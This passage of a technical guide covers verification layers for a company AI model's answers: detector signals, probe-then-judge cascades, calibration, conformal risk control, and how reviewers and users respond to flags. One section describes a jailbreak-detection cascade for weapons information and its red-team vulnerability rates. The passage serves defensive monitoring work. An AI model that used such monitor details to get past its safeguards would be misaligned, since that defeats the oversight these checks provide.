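| Repeated samples | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Model's verdict on its own answer | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the answering model | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| That probe plus one on a second model | 0.94 | 0.86 | Inferred: may help if the second model also reads the document | Inferred: may help if the second model sees the request and the tool descriptions |
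| Document check | Inferred: works if a correct document covers the claim | Inferred: works equally well, since repetition does not affect it | Measured: HaluGate's detector misses nearly half of unsupported tokens | Inferred: useful only if a document states how to use the tool |
| Exact check | Inferred: works for sums, identifiers and other checkable details | Inferred: same as for varying errors | Inferred: can find numbers or names that are missing from the document | Measured: Althoubi's checks caught 95.8% of invalid shell commands |

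A signal that scores high on its own may add little to the others. The probe scores highest in every column among the signals that use only the answering model, but only the study by Li, Ma and Wang measured how much a probe adds to a trained combination of output signals. That study did not separate consistent errors from varying ones, and it did not cover document faithfulness or tool calls. These gaps are the ones most worth filling with the company assistant's own data.

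### Measure conditional gain on the company's own answers

The procedure below adapts the method of Li, Ma and Wang. It works for any new signal, such as a probe, a judge or a set of extra samples.

1. **Collect graded answers and record every signal for each one.** The Qwen multiple-choice test had 1,750 answers, 318 of them wrong, and its interval for the gain ran from 0.019 to 0.039. At the company assistant's error rate of 5%, reviewers would need to grade about 6,400 random answers to find as many errors.
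2. **Split the data by question, as for training a probe.** If the assistant will have to deal with new policies or tools, hold some of those back as well.
3. **Build the strongest baseline that the current deployment allows.** Include the question, the full answer and any logprobs, samples or stated confidence that the layer already uses. Train it on the same labels that the new signal will use.
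4. **Compare the baseline with each of its parts.** If one signal does better alone than the combination, use that signal as the baseline or fix the combination. Otherwise the new signal will get credit for repairing it.
5. **Add the new signal as one more input.** Keep the answers, splits and training method the same. Train the combining step on scores for answers that the individual detectors have not seen.
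6. **Estimate the uncertainty of the gain.** Draw questions at random from the test set, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original. Calculate both AUROCs on it and subtract. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences gives an interval. If a question has several answers, draw them together.
7. **Count the extra errors caught.** If reviewers can check 2,000 answers a day, compare the number of wrong answers among the 2,000 riskiest with and without the new signal. A gain in AUROC may come from a part of the curve that the company never uses.
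8. **Repeat the measurement for each kind of failure.** To find consistent errors, generate ten more answers to each question that the assistant got wrong. This is affordable because it happens once, on a small set. With only 20 or 30 consistent errors, the interval will be wide, and the company should collect more before it relies on the result.
9. **Remove the existing signals one at a time.** If a probe makes repeated samples nearly redundant, the company can stop generating them for most answers. The saving may justify a small loss in AUROC.

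## Order the checks so that costly ones run rarely

A judge model that checks every answer from the company assistant costs $1,000 a day at one cent a call. Most of that money is spent on answers that a probe could have released at almost no cost. A cascade runs the cheap check on every answer and the costly one only when the cheap one is inconclusive.

### The two-threshold rule

For a first-stage risk score *r*, a lower threshold τ₁ and an upper threshold τ₂, Kramár and colleagues use a rule equivalent to

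$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{release} & \text{if } r \le \tau_1 \\ \text{ask the second stage} & \text{if } \tau_1 < r < \tau_2 \\ \text{flag} & \text{if } r \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

Suppose the company runs a probe first and a judge second. The judge catches 80% of the wrong answers it checks and wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Probe score | Wrong answers | Correct answers | Decision | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged |
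|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the band | 1,500 | 500 | Flag | 1,500 | 500 |
| In the band | 2,500 | 7,500 | Ask the judge | 2,000 | 375 |
| Below the band | 1,000 | 87,000 | Release | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | | 3,500 | 875 |

The layer flags 4,375 answers, 3,500 of them correctly, so its precision is 80%. It should have flagged 5,000, so its recall is 70%. Running the judge on 10,000 answers instead of 100,000 costs $100 a day.

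| Design | Judge calls | Cost of judge per day | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone, flag above the band | 0 | $0 | 30% | 75% |
| Probe alone, flag the band too | 0 | $0 | 80% | 33% |
| Probe, then judge | 10,000 | $100 | 70% | 80% |
| Judge alone | 100,000 | $1,000 | 80% | 46% |

The last row assumes that the judge does equally well on all traffic. The judge finds 500 more errors than the cascade, but it also flags 4,750 correct answers, compared with the cascade's 875. The probe would have released most of those 4,750.

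Even a perfect judge would raise the cascade's recall only to 80%. It would catch all 2,500 errors in the band, for a total of 4,000 out of 5,000, but the other 1,000 never reach it. The company could lower τ₁ to send the judge more answers, but the returns fall quickly. The judge's 10,000 calls find 2,000 errors, at 5 cents per error. Sending it the other 88,000 low-risk answers would cost $880 and find 800 more errors, at $1.10 per error, with 4,350 extra false alarms.

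### Why a probe suits the first stage

The first stage runs on everything, so the company pays its full cost on every answer. If the first stage costs *c*₁ per answer, the second *c*₂, and a fraction *f* of answers goes on, the average cost is

$$C = c_1 + f\,c_2$$

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two generations of a cascade at Anthropic that show how much *c*₁ matters. Both look for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model around its safeguards, in this case to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the older cascade, the first stage was a small language model that cost about a third as much as the second stage and passed on about 10% of exchanges. With *c*₂ = 1, the average cost is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it.

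The newer cascade starts with a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model it protects. The probe uses almost no compute and sends 5.5% of traffic to the next stage, so average compute falls to about 0.055. This estimate agrees with the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. The reduction is about fortyfold compared with their earlier design, which ran one large classifier on every exchange.

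A probe also tends to make different mistakes from a model that reads the text. On attacks written by human testers, the probe's scores correlated less with those of a fine-tuned classifier than two such classifiers' scores did with each other. The newer cascade therefore keeps the probe's opinion after the second stage has run. It combines the two logits (scores before conversion to probabilities) as

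$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

This system has one threshold instead of two. Every exchange the probe scores above it goes to the classifier, so the probe never refuses a request by itself. The company assistant could do the same by sending the 2,000 answers above the band to the judge as well. At the judge's usual rates, recall would fall from 70% to 64%, precision would rise from 80% to 89%, and the daily cost would be $120. That would suit a company that blocks flagged answers, because a false alarm does more damage when it blocks an answer than when it only adds a warning.

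Cunningham and colleagues ran the newer cascade on a month of production traffic in shadow mode, where it scored exchanges without acting on them. It would have refused 0.05% of queries, or fewer than one in 100 of those the probe sent on for further checking. Human testers then found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, against five in 569,000 for the older cascade. At the older cascade's rate, they would have found about 1.7 in 198,000 attempts, so the improvement may be due to chance. There is firmer evidence that the large cut in computation did not visibly weaken the protection.

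### Decide which cases go on

Two other studies put a probe before a language model but choose the cases differently.

| | McKenzie and colleagues | Kramár and colleagues | Cunningham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Conversations where a mistake could do serious harm | Requests for help with cyberattacks | Attempts to obtain weapons information |
| Model the probe reads | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
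| Cases sent on | A chosen percentage nearest the median probe score | Cases between two thresholds, about 8% | Cases above one threshold, 5.5% |
| Second stage | Prompted or fine-tuned models of 1 to 70 billion parameters | Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detection prompt | Fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Final decision | Average of both scores | The second stage's verdict | Weighted average of both logits |

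In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found that their probe was too weak to use alone. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best language model caught 55%. The probe did much better at false positive rates of 20% to 40%, which are tolerable when a false alarm only leads to a second check.

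The cascade did better than both of its parts with every second stage except the one that took the most computation, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. With that model, the cascade did about as well as the model alone, using a fraction of the computation. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model did as well when the cascade ran it on 40% of cases as it did alone on all of them. Adding a 1-billion-parameter model to the probe improved results even though the model did worse than the probe on its own, presumably because the two made different mistakes.

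The company should not copy the median rule, though. Half the conversations in McKenzie and colleagues' test sets were high-stakes, so the median score fell near the boundary between the two classes. Only 5% of the company assistant's answers are wrong. The 10% of answers nearest the median score are all among the 88,000 that the probe scores as safest, so the judge would use its 10,000 calls on answers that are nearly all correct.

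Kramár and colleagues set their two thresholds separately, using validation data and a weighted error that counts false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. They also report that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly 1/50 of its cost. If all prompts cost the same, checking 8% of them would cost about 1/12 as much as running Flash on everything, so the two figures may come from different threshold settings.

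The error bars are wide and overlap at most settings, so the evidence for similar accuracy at a much lower cost is stronger than the evidence for better accuracy. Sending more prompts to Flash than the best setting did raised the error again, which can happen when the second stage overrules a correct first stage. Gemini 2.5 Pro was no better than Flash as a second stage at any level of spending. A builder should therefore compare second stages on the cases in the band rather than assume the more expensive model is the better check.

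All three systems detect risky content, not factual errors. The cost formula and the benefit of combining checks that make different mistakes also apply to a verification layer. The share of cases to send to the second stage does not carry over, because it depends on the probe and on how common errors are. The second stage may also be weaker at detecting factual errors. A larger model can often recognise a dangerous request just by reading it, but "60 days" looks as plausible as "30 days" to any model that hasn't seen the expenses policy. To catch factual errors, the second stage usually needs documents or other information that the first stage lacks.

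### Cascades tested on factual error

There is less evidence on factual errors. Bhatnagar and colleagues proposed sending risky questions to a stronger model, but they tested only the detector that would select those questions. Two other studies each tested a complete sequence of checks, and neither sequence needs access to the answering model's activations.

Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, use only text:

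1. Sample several answers from the model and have an entailment model compare every pair.
2. Compute the disagreement, which is 1 minus the average entailment score.
3. Release the answer if the disagreement is low and flag it if it is high.
4. If it is in between, sample answers from a second model and compute the disagreement between the two models' answers. Flag the original answer if this exceeds a separate threshold.

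They tested the method on three question-answering datasets and 20 pairs of models, and report that it kept detection performance high while considerably reducing computation. They also trained a neural network on the pairwise scores to estimate the best result self-comparison could give. Existing methods were already close to that limit, but adding the second model's answers raised it, sometimes even when the second model was weaker.

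This design has two problems for the company assistant. The first stage is meant to be the cheap one, but it samples every question several times. That cost $3,750 a day in the earlier estimate, with five samples and no reasoning tokens, whereas judging every answer costs only $1,000. The design also releases errors that are consistent across samples before the second model can check them.

When a closed API returns logprobs, averaging them takes almost no compute and can replace the probe. Stated confidence takes nearly as little, but if a model claims 95% for most answers, no threshold can separate a useful band of them. If the layer receives only text, the company can have an open model read the finished answer and run a probe on that model.

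Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, built such a probe for answers based on documents. An open model reads the documents, question and answer in one pass, and logistic regression on its averaged activations estimates whether the answer contains anything unsupported. This took 60 ms with a 3-billion-parameter model and had an AUROC of 0.879, compared with 198 ms and 0.894 for a 14-billion-parameter model. One probe worked on answers from six models, including GPT-4. When the researchers left one of the six out of the training data, AUROC fell by no more than about 0.02, so a company could probably keep the probe for a while after changing its assistant's model.

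Prompting the same open models to say whether the answer was unsupported worked far worse, with AUROCs from 0.418 to 0.728. The test used only one untuned prompt, so these models could do better with a different one. Still, a small prompted judge may perform worse than the probe that runs before it.

Rathmayr and colleagues also found a case where routing did worse than running both checks. They sent the uncertain cases from LettuceDetect, a model that marks unsupported tokens, to the probe and replaced LettuceDetect's score with the probe's. AUROC rose by 0.019 to 0.029, but F1 fell by 0.026 to 0.042 even at the best threshold. Averaging the two scores on every answer raised AUROC from 0.864 to 0.924. It also raised F1 from 0.792 to 0.820, but part of that gain came from choosing the weights on the test data; with equal weights, F1 was 0.804.

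Routing did badly because it mixed scores from two detectors whose scores are distributed differently, so no single threshold suited both. The company can avoid this by giving each stage its own threshold, as Xue and colleagues do, or by calibrating both scores first. LettuceDetect takes 81 ms and the probe 60 to 198 ms, so skipping one of them saves little. The company should therefore run both on every answer and use the cascade only for a judge that costs a cent and takes seconds.

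### Errors that pass both stages

In the worked example, 1,500 wrong answers still reach employees. The probe released 1,000 of them and the judge accepted the other 500. The example's 80% catch rate is for wrong answers in the band, where a judge's published accuracy may not hold. If the probe and the judge detect the same obvious mistakes, the probe has already removed them, leaving only the harder ones for the judge.

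Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, tested GPT-4o mini as a verifier of answers to mathematics problems. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers written by a 0.5-billion-parameter model and 55% of those written by a 14-billion-parameter model. A company that upgrades its assistant but keeps the same verifier may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

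A stronger verifier missed fewer errors but raised more false alarms. When a 7-billion-parameter model answered harder problems, GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers and GPT-4.1 accepted only about 5%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, so it rejected roughly 15% of the correct ones. If the company's judge caught 95% of the errors in the band and wrongly flagged 15% of the correct answers, recall would rise from 70% to 77.5%, but precision would fall from 80% to about 70%. The verifier results come from small samples on one kind of task, so the company would have to test its own judge.

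Errors that both stages miss do not appear in the layer's own statistics. In one of Rajput and colleagues' experiments, the verifier's estimated error rate stayed near 3% while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. Only labels from outside the cascade, such as human grades on a random sample of released answers, can reveal such a gap.

The second stage should use different evidence from the first. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) argues that uncertainty scores and activations are best at catching errors that show up as variation, while reliable external evidence can also reveal a fact the model lacks.

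The 1,000 errors below the band never reach the judge, however good its documents are, so the company needs another way to send some of them there. Suppose it runs a fast document check on every answer, and this check finds a contradiction in 400 of those errors and in 1% of the 87,000 correct answers. The judge then gets 1,270 more answers, at a cost of about $13 a day. At its usual rates it catches 320 more errors, so recall rises from 70% to 76%, and the highest possible recall rises from 80% to 88%. A fixed rule can also send every answer on a sensitive topic, such as payroll, to the judge regardless of the probe's score.

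### Streaming

A cascade has a low average delay, but some answers can still take too long. Suppose, as before, that the assistant needs four seconds to write an answer, the judge needs three, and users will tolerate five. If the judge waits for the finished answer, the average is 4.3 seconds, but the 10,000 answers in the band take seven.

The layer can start the second stage before the answer is complete. Cunningham and colleagues' system can do this because its probe scores an exchange while the model is still writing. The company assistant could score its answer a sentence at a time, hold back the first sentence whose score enters the band, and send it to the judge while the model keeps writing in the background. Employees would see a pause only when a sentence is held back. If the probe also scores the question, the layer can search for the policy while the model writes, so the evidence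 is ready for the judge.

If the probe scores every token, a builder should set the thresholds using each complete answer's highest score. Thresholds based on single-token scores would send far more answers to the judge than planned.

Smoothing the scores reduces this problem but may not suit factual errors. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on averages over 16 tokens. Harmful instructions usually continue for many tokens, but a wrong number may occupy only one. If "60" scores 5 and the 15 tokens around it score −1, the average is −0.63, which hides the error. The company should test a shorter window, or none, before adopting this part of the design.

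### When a stage times out

The layer needs a rule for answers the judge does not assess in time. In the example, a quarter of the answers in the band are wrong, five times the usual rate. If the judge times out on 2% of its calls, 200 answers a day have no verdict, and about 50 of those are wrong and 150 correct. Releasing all 200 lets through about 40 errors that the judge would have caught, while withholding them blocks about 140 correct answers that it would have passed.

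The right choice depends on how the output will be used. The assistant can show a meeting summary with a note that the check did not finish, but it should hold a payment or a change to a record until a check succeeds. For cases in between, the layer can fall back on the probe and flag only answers in the upper part of the band. This fallback needs its own threshold, set in advance using only the probe's scores.

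A failure of the probe is more disruptive. If the layer sends every unscored answer to the judge, daily calls rise from 10,000 to 100,000, and the judge may reach its rate limit and time out as well. The company should cap these calls, reserve them for tool calls and sensitive topics, and send other answers with a notice. In both kinds of failure, the company should log answers that missed a check as unchecked, because counting them as passed would make the layer look most accurate when it was not working.

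## Set thresholds and decide what happens to a flagged answer

Suppose the company assistant has a single detector that catches 80% of wrong answers and flags 10% of correct ones. Each day it flags 4,000 of the 5,000 wrong answers and 9,500 of the 95,000 correct ones. Only about 30% of these 13,500 flagged answers are wrong, and reviewers can check 2,000 a day.

### Precision falls as errors become rarer

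The same detector gives very different results where the error rate differs. The table shows the flags per 100,000 answers.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16,000 | 8,000 | 67% |
| 5% | 4,000 | 9,500 | 30% |
| 1% | 800 | 9,900 | 7.5% |

The relation is simplest in odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability of its opposite:

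$$\text{odds that a flagged answer is wrong} = \text{odds that any answer is wrong} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{false positive rate}}$$

If 5% of answers are wrong, and the detector flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones, the odds that a flagged answer is wrong are (5/95) × (0.8/0.1) = 0.42, or a probability of 30%. If only 1% of answers are wrong, recall would have to be 99 times the false positive rate for half the flags to be right. With a recall of 80%, that means flagging only 0.8% of correct answers.

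Error rates also differ within one product. If the assistant is wrong on 20% of database questions and 1% of meeting notes, a single threshold will produce useful flags on the database questions and mostly false alarms on the meeting notes. Precision also falls after an upgrade to a better model, even if the detector works as well as before, because fewer answers are wrong.

### Review an answer when the expected saving exceeds the cost

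Low precision does not by itself make a flag worthless. If *p* is the probability that an answer is wrong, *L* the loss that a review avoids when it is, and *c* the cost of the review, reviewing pays when

$$p\,L > c, \qquad \text{that is, when } p > \frac{c}{L}$$

If a review costs $2 and a wrong answer costs $50, the threshold is 4%. It is 0.4% for a payroll answer that could cost $500, and 40% for a meeting note that could cost $5. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) traces the general result to classical work on classifiers that can decline to answer, which shows that the best rule is to set a threshold on the calibrated probability of error.

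At an error rate of 1%, the company would spend $21,400 on reviewing 10,700 flagged answers and avoid $40,000 in losses, although 92.5% of the flags are false. But the cost rule applies to each answer, and the average can hide reviews that cost more than they save. If 8,000 of the flagged answers each have a 3% chance of being wrong, reviewing them costs $16,000 and avoids $12,000 in losses. Skipping those reviews raises the net saving from $18,600 to $22,600.

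If reviewers can check only 2,000 answers, the company sends them the 2,000 with the highest expected loss, *pL*. It can then estimate the value of more capacity from the unreviewed answer with the highest expected loss. If that answer has a risk of 30% and a possible loss of $50, one more review would cost $2 and avoid a loss of $15 on average.

### Turn scores into probabilities

The cost rule needs calibrated scores. If a detector reports a 30% risk as 3%, the layer releases the answer. In Kotte's tests of six open models, average confidence ranged from 74% to 97%, while the actual error on the eight datasets ranged from 3% to 80%.

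Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to labelled answers that played no part in training the detector. For a raw score *s*, the probability of error is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(As+B)}}$$

Software chooses *A* and *B* to minimize the logistic loss, just as it would to train a probe with a single input. If the fit gives *A* = 4 and *B* = −5, a raw score of 0.9 becomes a risk of 20% and a raw score of 0.2 becomes 1.5%. The 4% threshold corresponds to a raw score of about 0.46.

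Isotonic regression doesn't assume a particular curve. It requires only that the estimated risk never falls as the raw score rises. Where the observed error rates break this rule, it merges neighbouring groups until they comply. The method works on individual answers, but groups show the idea:

| Raw score | Answers | Wrong | Observed error rate | Isotonic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 to 0.2 | 2,000 | 20 | 1% | 1% |
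| 0.2 to 0.4 | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 3% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 3% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 500 | 50 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 500 | 120 | 24% | 24% |

If the company used the observed rates directly, it would review the second group and release the third, even though the detector scores the third as riskier. Isotonic regression pools the two groups, which have 60 errors in 2,000 answers, and gives both an estimated error rate of 3%.

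Platt scaling estimates only two numbers, so it can work with a few hundred labelled answers, but it fits badly if the true relation isn't S-shaped. Isotonic regression can follow other shapes but needs more labels, and it loses some of the ranking because it gives many answers the same score. A random sample of 1,000 answers from the company assistant contains only about 50 errors, so Platt scaling is the safer choice at first.

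Both methods reproduce the error rate of the answers used to fit them. If the error rate falls from 5% to 1% and the detector otherwise behaves as before, the company can correct a score by multiplying its odds by (1/99)/(5/95), or 0.19. A score of 20% then becomes 4.6%, just above the review threshold.

### Trade answers for accuracy

In selective prediction, a system answers when its estimated risk is low enough and declines otherwise. The risk–coverage curve plots the error rate among the released answers against the share of questions answered. The probe in the earlier cascade example gives three points on such a curve if the layer withholds answers instead of sending them to a judge:

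| Answers withheld | Share answered | Wrong, as a share of released answers | Wrong and released, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| The 2,000 riskiest | 98% | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| The 12,000 riskiest | 88% | 1.1% | 1.0% |

The last two columns are close here because the layer answers most questions. They diverge when it withholds many answers, so you can't infer much about one from a target for the other.

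No detector can avoid withholding answers if the model's error rate is above the target. With an error rate μ and a target α for the error among released answers, Kotte gives the minimum share to withhold as

$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

To meet a 1% target, the company assistant would have to withhold at least 4/99 of its answers, or about 4%. A perfect detector would withhold 4,040 wrong answers and release the other 960 with all the correct ones. In Kotte's tests, the models were wrong 80% of the time on one set of open-domain questions, so meeting a 10% target there would mean withholding at least 78% of answers. A builder can do this calculation before testing any detector.

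An alternative is to train the model to decline by penalizing wrong answers. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −λ and no answer scores 0, answering has a positive expected score only when the probability of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) compared this training with an external threshold on competition mathematics problems, using Qwen3-8B with a limit of about 4,000 tokens per problem. The table gives results as shares of all problems.

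| Method | Correct answers submitted | Wrong answers submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers only | 41.4% | 18.9% |
| Same reward with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers | 29.4% | 10.2% |
| Reward for correct answers only, plus an external threshold | 33.9% | 7.1% |

The external threshold gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than the penalty. Chen and Li argue that a penalty can make a weak model less likely to attempt the problems it needs to learn from. An external threshold is also easier to change, because the company can tighten it for payroll without retraining the model.

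### Conformal risk control

The simplest way to set a threshold is to choose one that meets the target on labelled answers. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tunes thresholds this way on held-out data and claims no formal guarantee. A threshold chosen this way may meet the target on those answers partly by luck.

Conformal risk control adds a small correction for this. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start with a loss between 0 and *B* for each of *n* labelled cases, and a setting λ that makes the system stricter as it rises. With R̂(λ) for the average loss at that setting, they choose the least strict setting that satisfies

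$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

For a verification layer, the loss can be 1 if it releases a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, so *B* = 1. Suppose the company has 999 labelled answers to database questions, about 200 of them wrong, and a target of 5%. The condition becomes

$$0.999\,\hat{R}(\lambda) + 0.001 \le 0.05$$

so the observed risk can be at most 4.9%, which allows 49 wrong answers to pass. The company sorts the wrong answers from the lowest risk score to the highest, takes the score of the 50th, and releases only answers that score below it.

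The extra term stands for the next answer, whose label no one knows yet. If that answer comes from the same source as the other 999, it is equally likely to be any one of the 1,000. In the worst case it too is wrong and passes, which brings the total to 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The argument works for any detector, although a poor one will withhold many correct answers to meet the target.

The same 5% target would be almost useless for the assistant's traffic as a whole, because the overall error rate is already 5% and the rule would release nearly everything. A 1% target would allow 9 wrong answers among 999 released.

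#### What the guarantee covers

The target limits the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer, counting withheld answers as harmless. It does not limit the error rate among the answers employees see. In Chen and Li's tests on a harder mathematics benchmark, a 6.5% target reduced wrong submissions from 30.3% to 5.8% of all problems. Correct submissions made up 16.7%, so about one in four submitted answers was still wrong.

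The method requires a loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. The error rate among released answers doesn't meet this condition, because withholding a correct answer raises it. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition the actual risk can exceed the target by almost any amount. A related method, Learn-then-Test, can certify a limit on the error rate among released answers with high probability, but it needs enough accurate answers to pass the threshold. Chen and Li calculate that certifying a 10% limit with ten candidate thresholds and 90% confidence requires at least 44 accepted answers with no errors. On the harder benchmark, their detector obtained only 3 certificates in 72 attempts, all for a limit of 30%.

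*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the guarantee is also an average over both the choice of calibration data and the new case. A company has only one calibration set, so its threshold may be too lenient. When Chen and Li calibrated on the same kind of problem as the test, 28 of 36 settings met the target on the test set. The guarantee also doesn't apply to each topic separately, so payroll answers could exceed 5% while others stay far below it. A company that needs a limit for payroll has to calibrate on payroll answers.

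#### Why it fails under distribution shift

The argument about the 1,000th answer fails if new questions differ from the calibration set. Suppose 10% of next month's database questions concern a new table, and the assistant gets them all wrong with low risk scores. If 5% of the other questions get wrong answers, the overall rate is 0.9 × 5% + 10%, or 14.5%. Chen and Li show that, in general, the rate is at most the target plus the total variation distance between the old and new data. That distance is at most 10 percentage points here, so the rate cannot exceed 15%.

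With thresholds taken from a different mathematics benchmark, a smaller model submitted wrong answers to 9.8% and 12.8% of problems at two token limits, against a target of 6.5%. Kotte transferred thresholds between datasets in 16 tests, and 14 missed the target. These tests were severe, since the models were wrong on at least 40% of the new data and the target was 10%. Adjusting the threshold as results arrived did not fix the problem. A monitor that withheld answers until it had enough evidence never missed the target, but it needed the correct result even for the answers it withheld.

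Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the company can reweight the calibration cases if it knows how its traffic has changed. If payroll questions double as a share of traffic, each payroll case gets twice its old weight. This corrects for a new mix of questions, but not for a model that has become worse at answering them.

#### The labels have to be right

*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies models that turn questions into database queries, as the company assistant does. The usual test accepts a query if it returns the same result as a reference query on one database. A query with a different meaning from the reference can pass because the two happen to return the same result on that data.

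The researchers set thresholds for a 10% target with these labels, and the measured risk on new questions was about 10%. When two database experts judged answers from two of the models, the risk was 20.0% and 17.2%. A stricter test on many databases was not a reliable substitute for the experts, who judged only about 37% of the answers it rejected to be wrong. A company should therefore have experts grade at least part of its calibration set before it quotes the target.

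*IntroConformal* (2026) extends the method from text-only models to models that describe images, and finds that the test risk stayed below the guaranteed level. Stricter targets again meant more withheld answers.

### Choose an action for each flag

A threshold settles which answers need attention. The right response depends on the probable kind of error and on what the company can afford.

| Action | Where it helps most | Main weakness |
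|---|---|---|
| Show a warning | Low-stakes answers that the reader can check | Readers may ignore it |
| Regenerate the answer | Errors that vary between samples | A consistent error comes back |
| Retrieve evidence and rewrite | Facts that a current document covers | The search may find nothing, or an old version |
| Route to a stronger model | Questions that need difficult reasoning | The stronger model may not know the company's facts either |
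| Abstain | Costly errors with no evidence available | The employee also loses answers that were correct |
| Ask a person | Answers with a high risk and a high possible loss | Delay and limited capacity |

The company can compare actions by adding the cost of each to the expected loss that remains after it. The next table uses invented figures, in which a wrong answer costs $50. Retrieving evidence costs $0.10 and corrects 60% of errors, human review costs $2 and catches 95%, and abstaining costs $5 because the employee has to ask someone else.

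| Action | Risk of 2% | Risk of 20% | Risk of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | $1.00 | $10.00 | $20.00 |
| Retrieve evidence and rewrite | $0.50 | $4.10 | $8.10 |
| Abstain | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Ask a person | $2.05 | $2.50 | $3.00 |

Retrieval is cheapest at a risk of 2%, and human review is cheapest at 20% and 40%. The two cost the same at a risk of about 11%, so adding automatic retrieval raises the threshold for human review from 4% to about 11%. If no reviewer is available, the layer should retrieve evidence at 20% and abstain at 40%.

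Regenerating until an answer passes can let wrong answers past the detector. Suppose the model is wrong every time it answers a particular question, and the detector misses 20% of wrong answers. With up to three attempts, the chance that a wrong answer passes rises from 20% to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, assuming the detector's misses are independent. The company should limit the number of attempts and calibrate the threshold on the final output of the whole procedure, including any second-stage check under the two-threshold rule.

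Deleting only the flagged claims has a similar problem. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) notes that a filtered answer often needs repair to read well, and that a language model doing the repair may invent new claims. The layer should therefore score the repaired text again.

### Whether people heed warnings

In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a survey of users' experiences, 20% of participants suggested that models should consistently cite sources, 16% wanted clear warnings, and several proposed a confidence score.

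Warnings do not necessarily make people more accurate. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or words shaded by token probability.

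| Display | Agreed with the model | Clicked a link | Searched the web | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 67% | 56% | 34% | 66% |
| Score for the whole answer | 66% | No significant change | No significant change | 62% |
| Score for each reasoning step | 67% | 32% | 25% | 65% |
| Shaded words | 73% | No significant change | No significant change | 65% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Shaded words made participants agree with the model more often, and scores for reasoning steps made them check outside sources less. Participants may have treated the scores as a substitute for checking.

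The experiment used existing scores, which are often overconfident, and displayed them with every answer. A rare warning backed by a calibrated detector might work better. Wording may also matter, since Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. Until the company has tested its own warning on employees, it should assume that the warning prevents few errors and use it only for answers it would be willing to release without one.

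#### Reviewers who see mostly false flags

Bouchard and Chauhan argue for sending the least certain answers to human reviewers, because checking every answer is impractical and a random sample is unlikely to be enough in high-risk uses. But when flagging has a precision of 7.5%, reviewers see about 12 correct answers for each wrong one. In visual search tasks such as baggage screening, people miss more targets when targets are rare. Reviewers of text may have the same problem, though the medical experiment cannot show this because half of its answers were wrong.

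If reviewers catch only a share *q* of the errors they review, the cost rule's threshold becomes *c*/(*qL*). With *q* = 0.6, it rises from 4% to 6.7%. The company can measure *q* by mixing answers it knows to be wrong into the review queue. It can also show reviewers the disputed claim beside the relevant passage, so that they can dismiss a false flag in seconds and are less likely to miss a real error.

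### Alarms accumulate in agents

An agent may take dozens of steps to finish one task, and each step is another chance for a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags a share *f* of correct steps, and the alarms are independent, the probability of interrupting an error-free task of *k* steps is

$$1-(1-f)^k$$

| False alarm rate per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 1% | 5% | 22% |
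| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 2% | 10% | 33% | 87% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |

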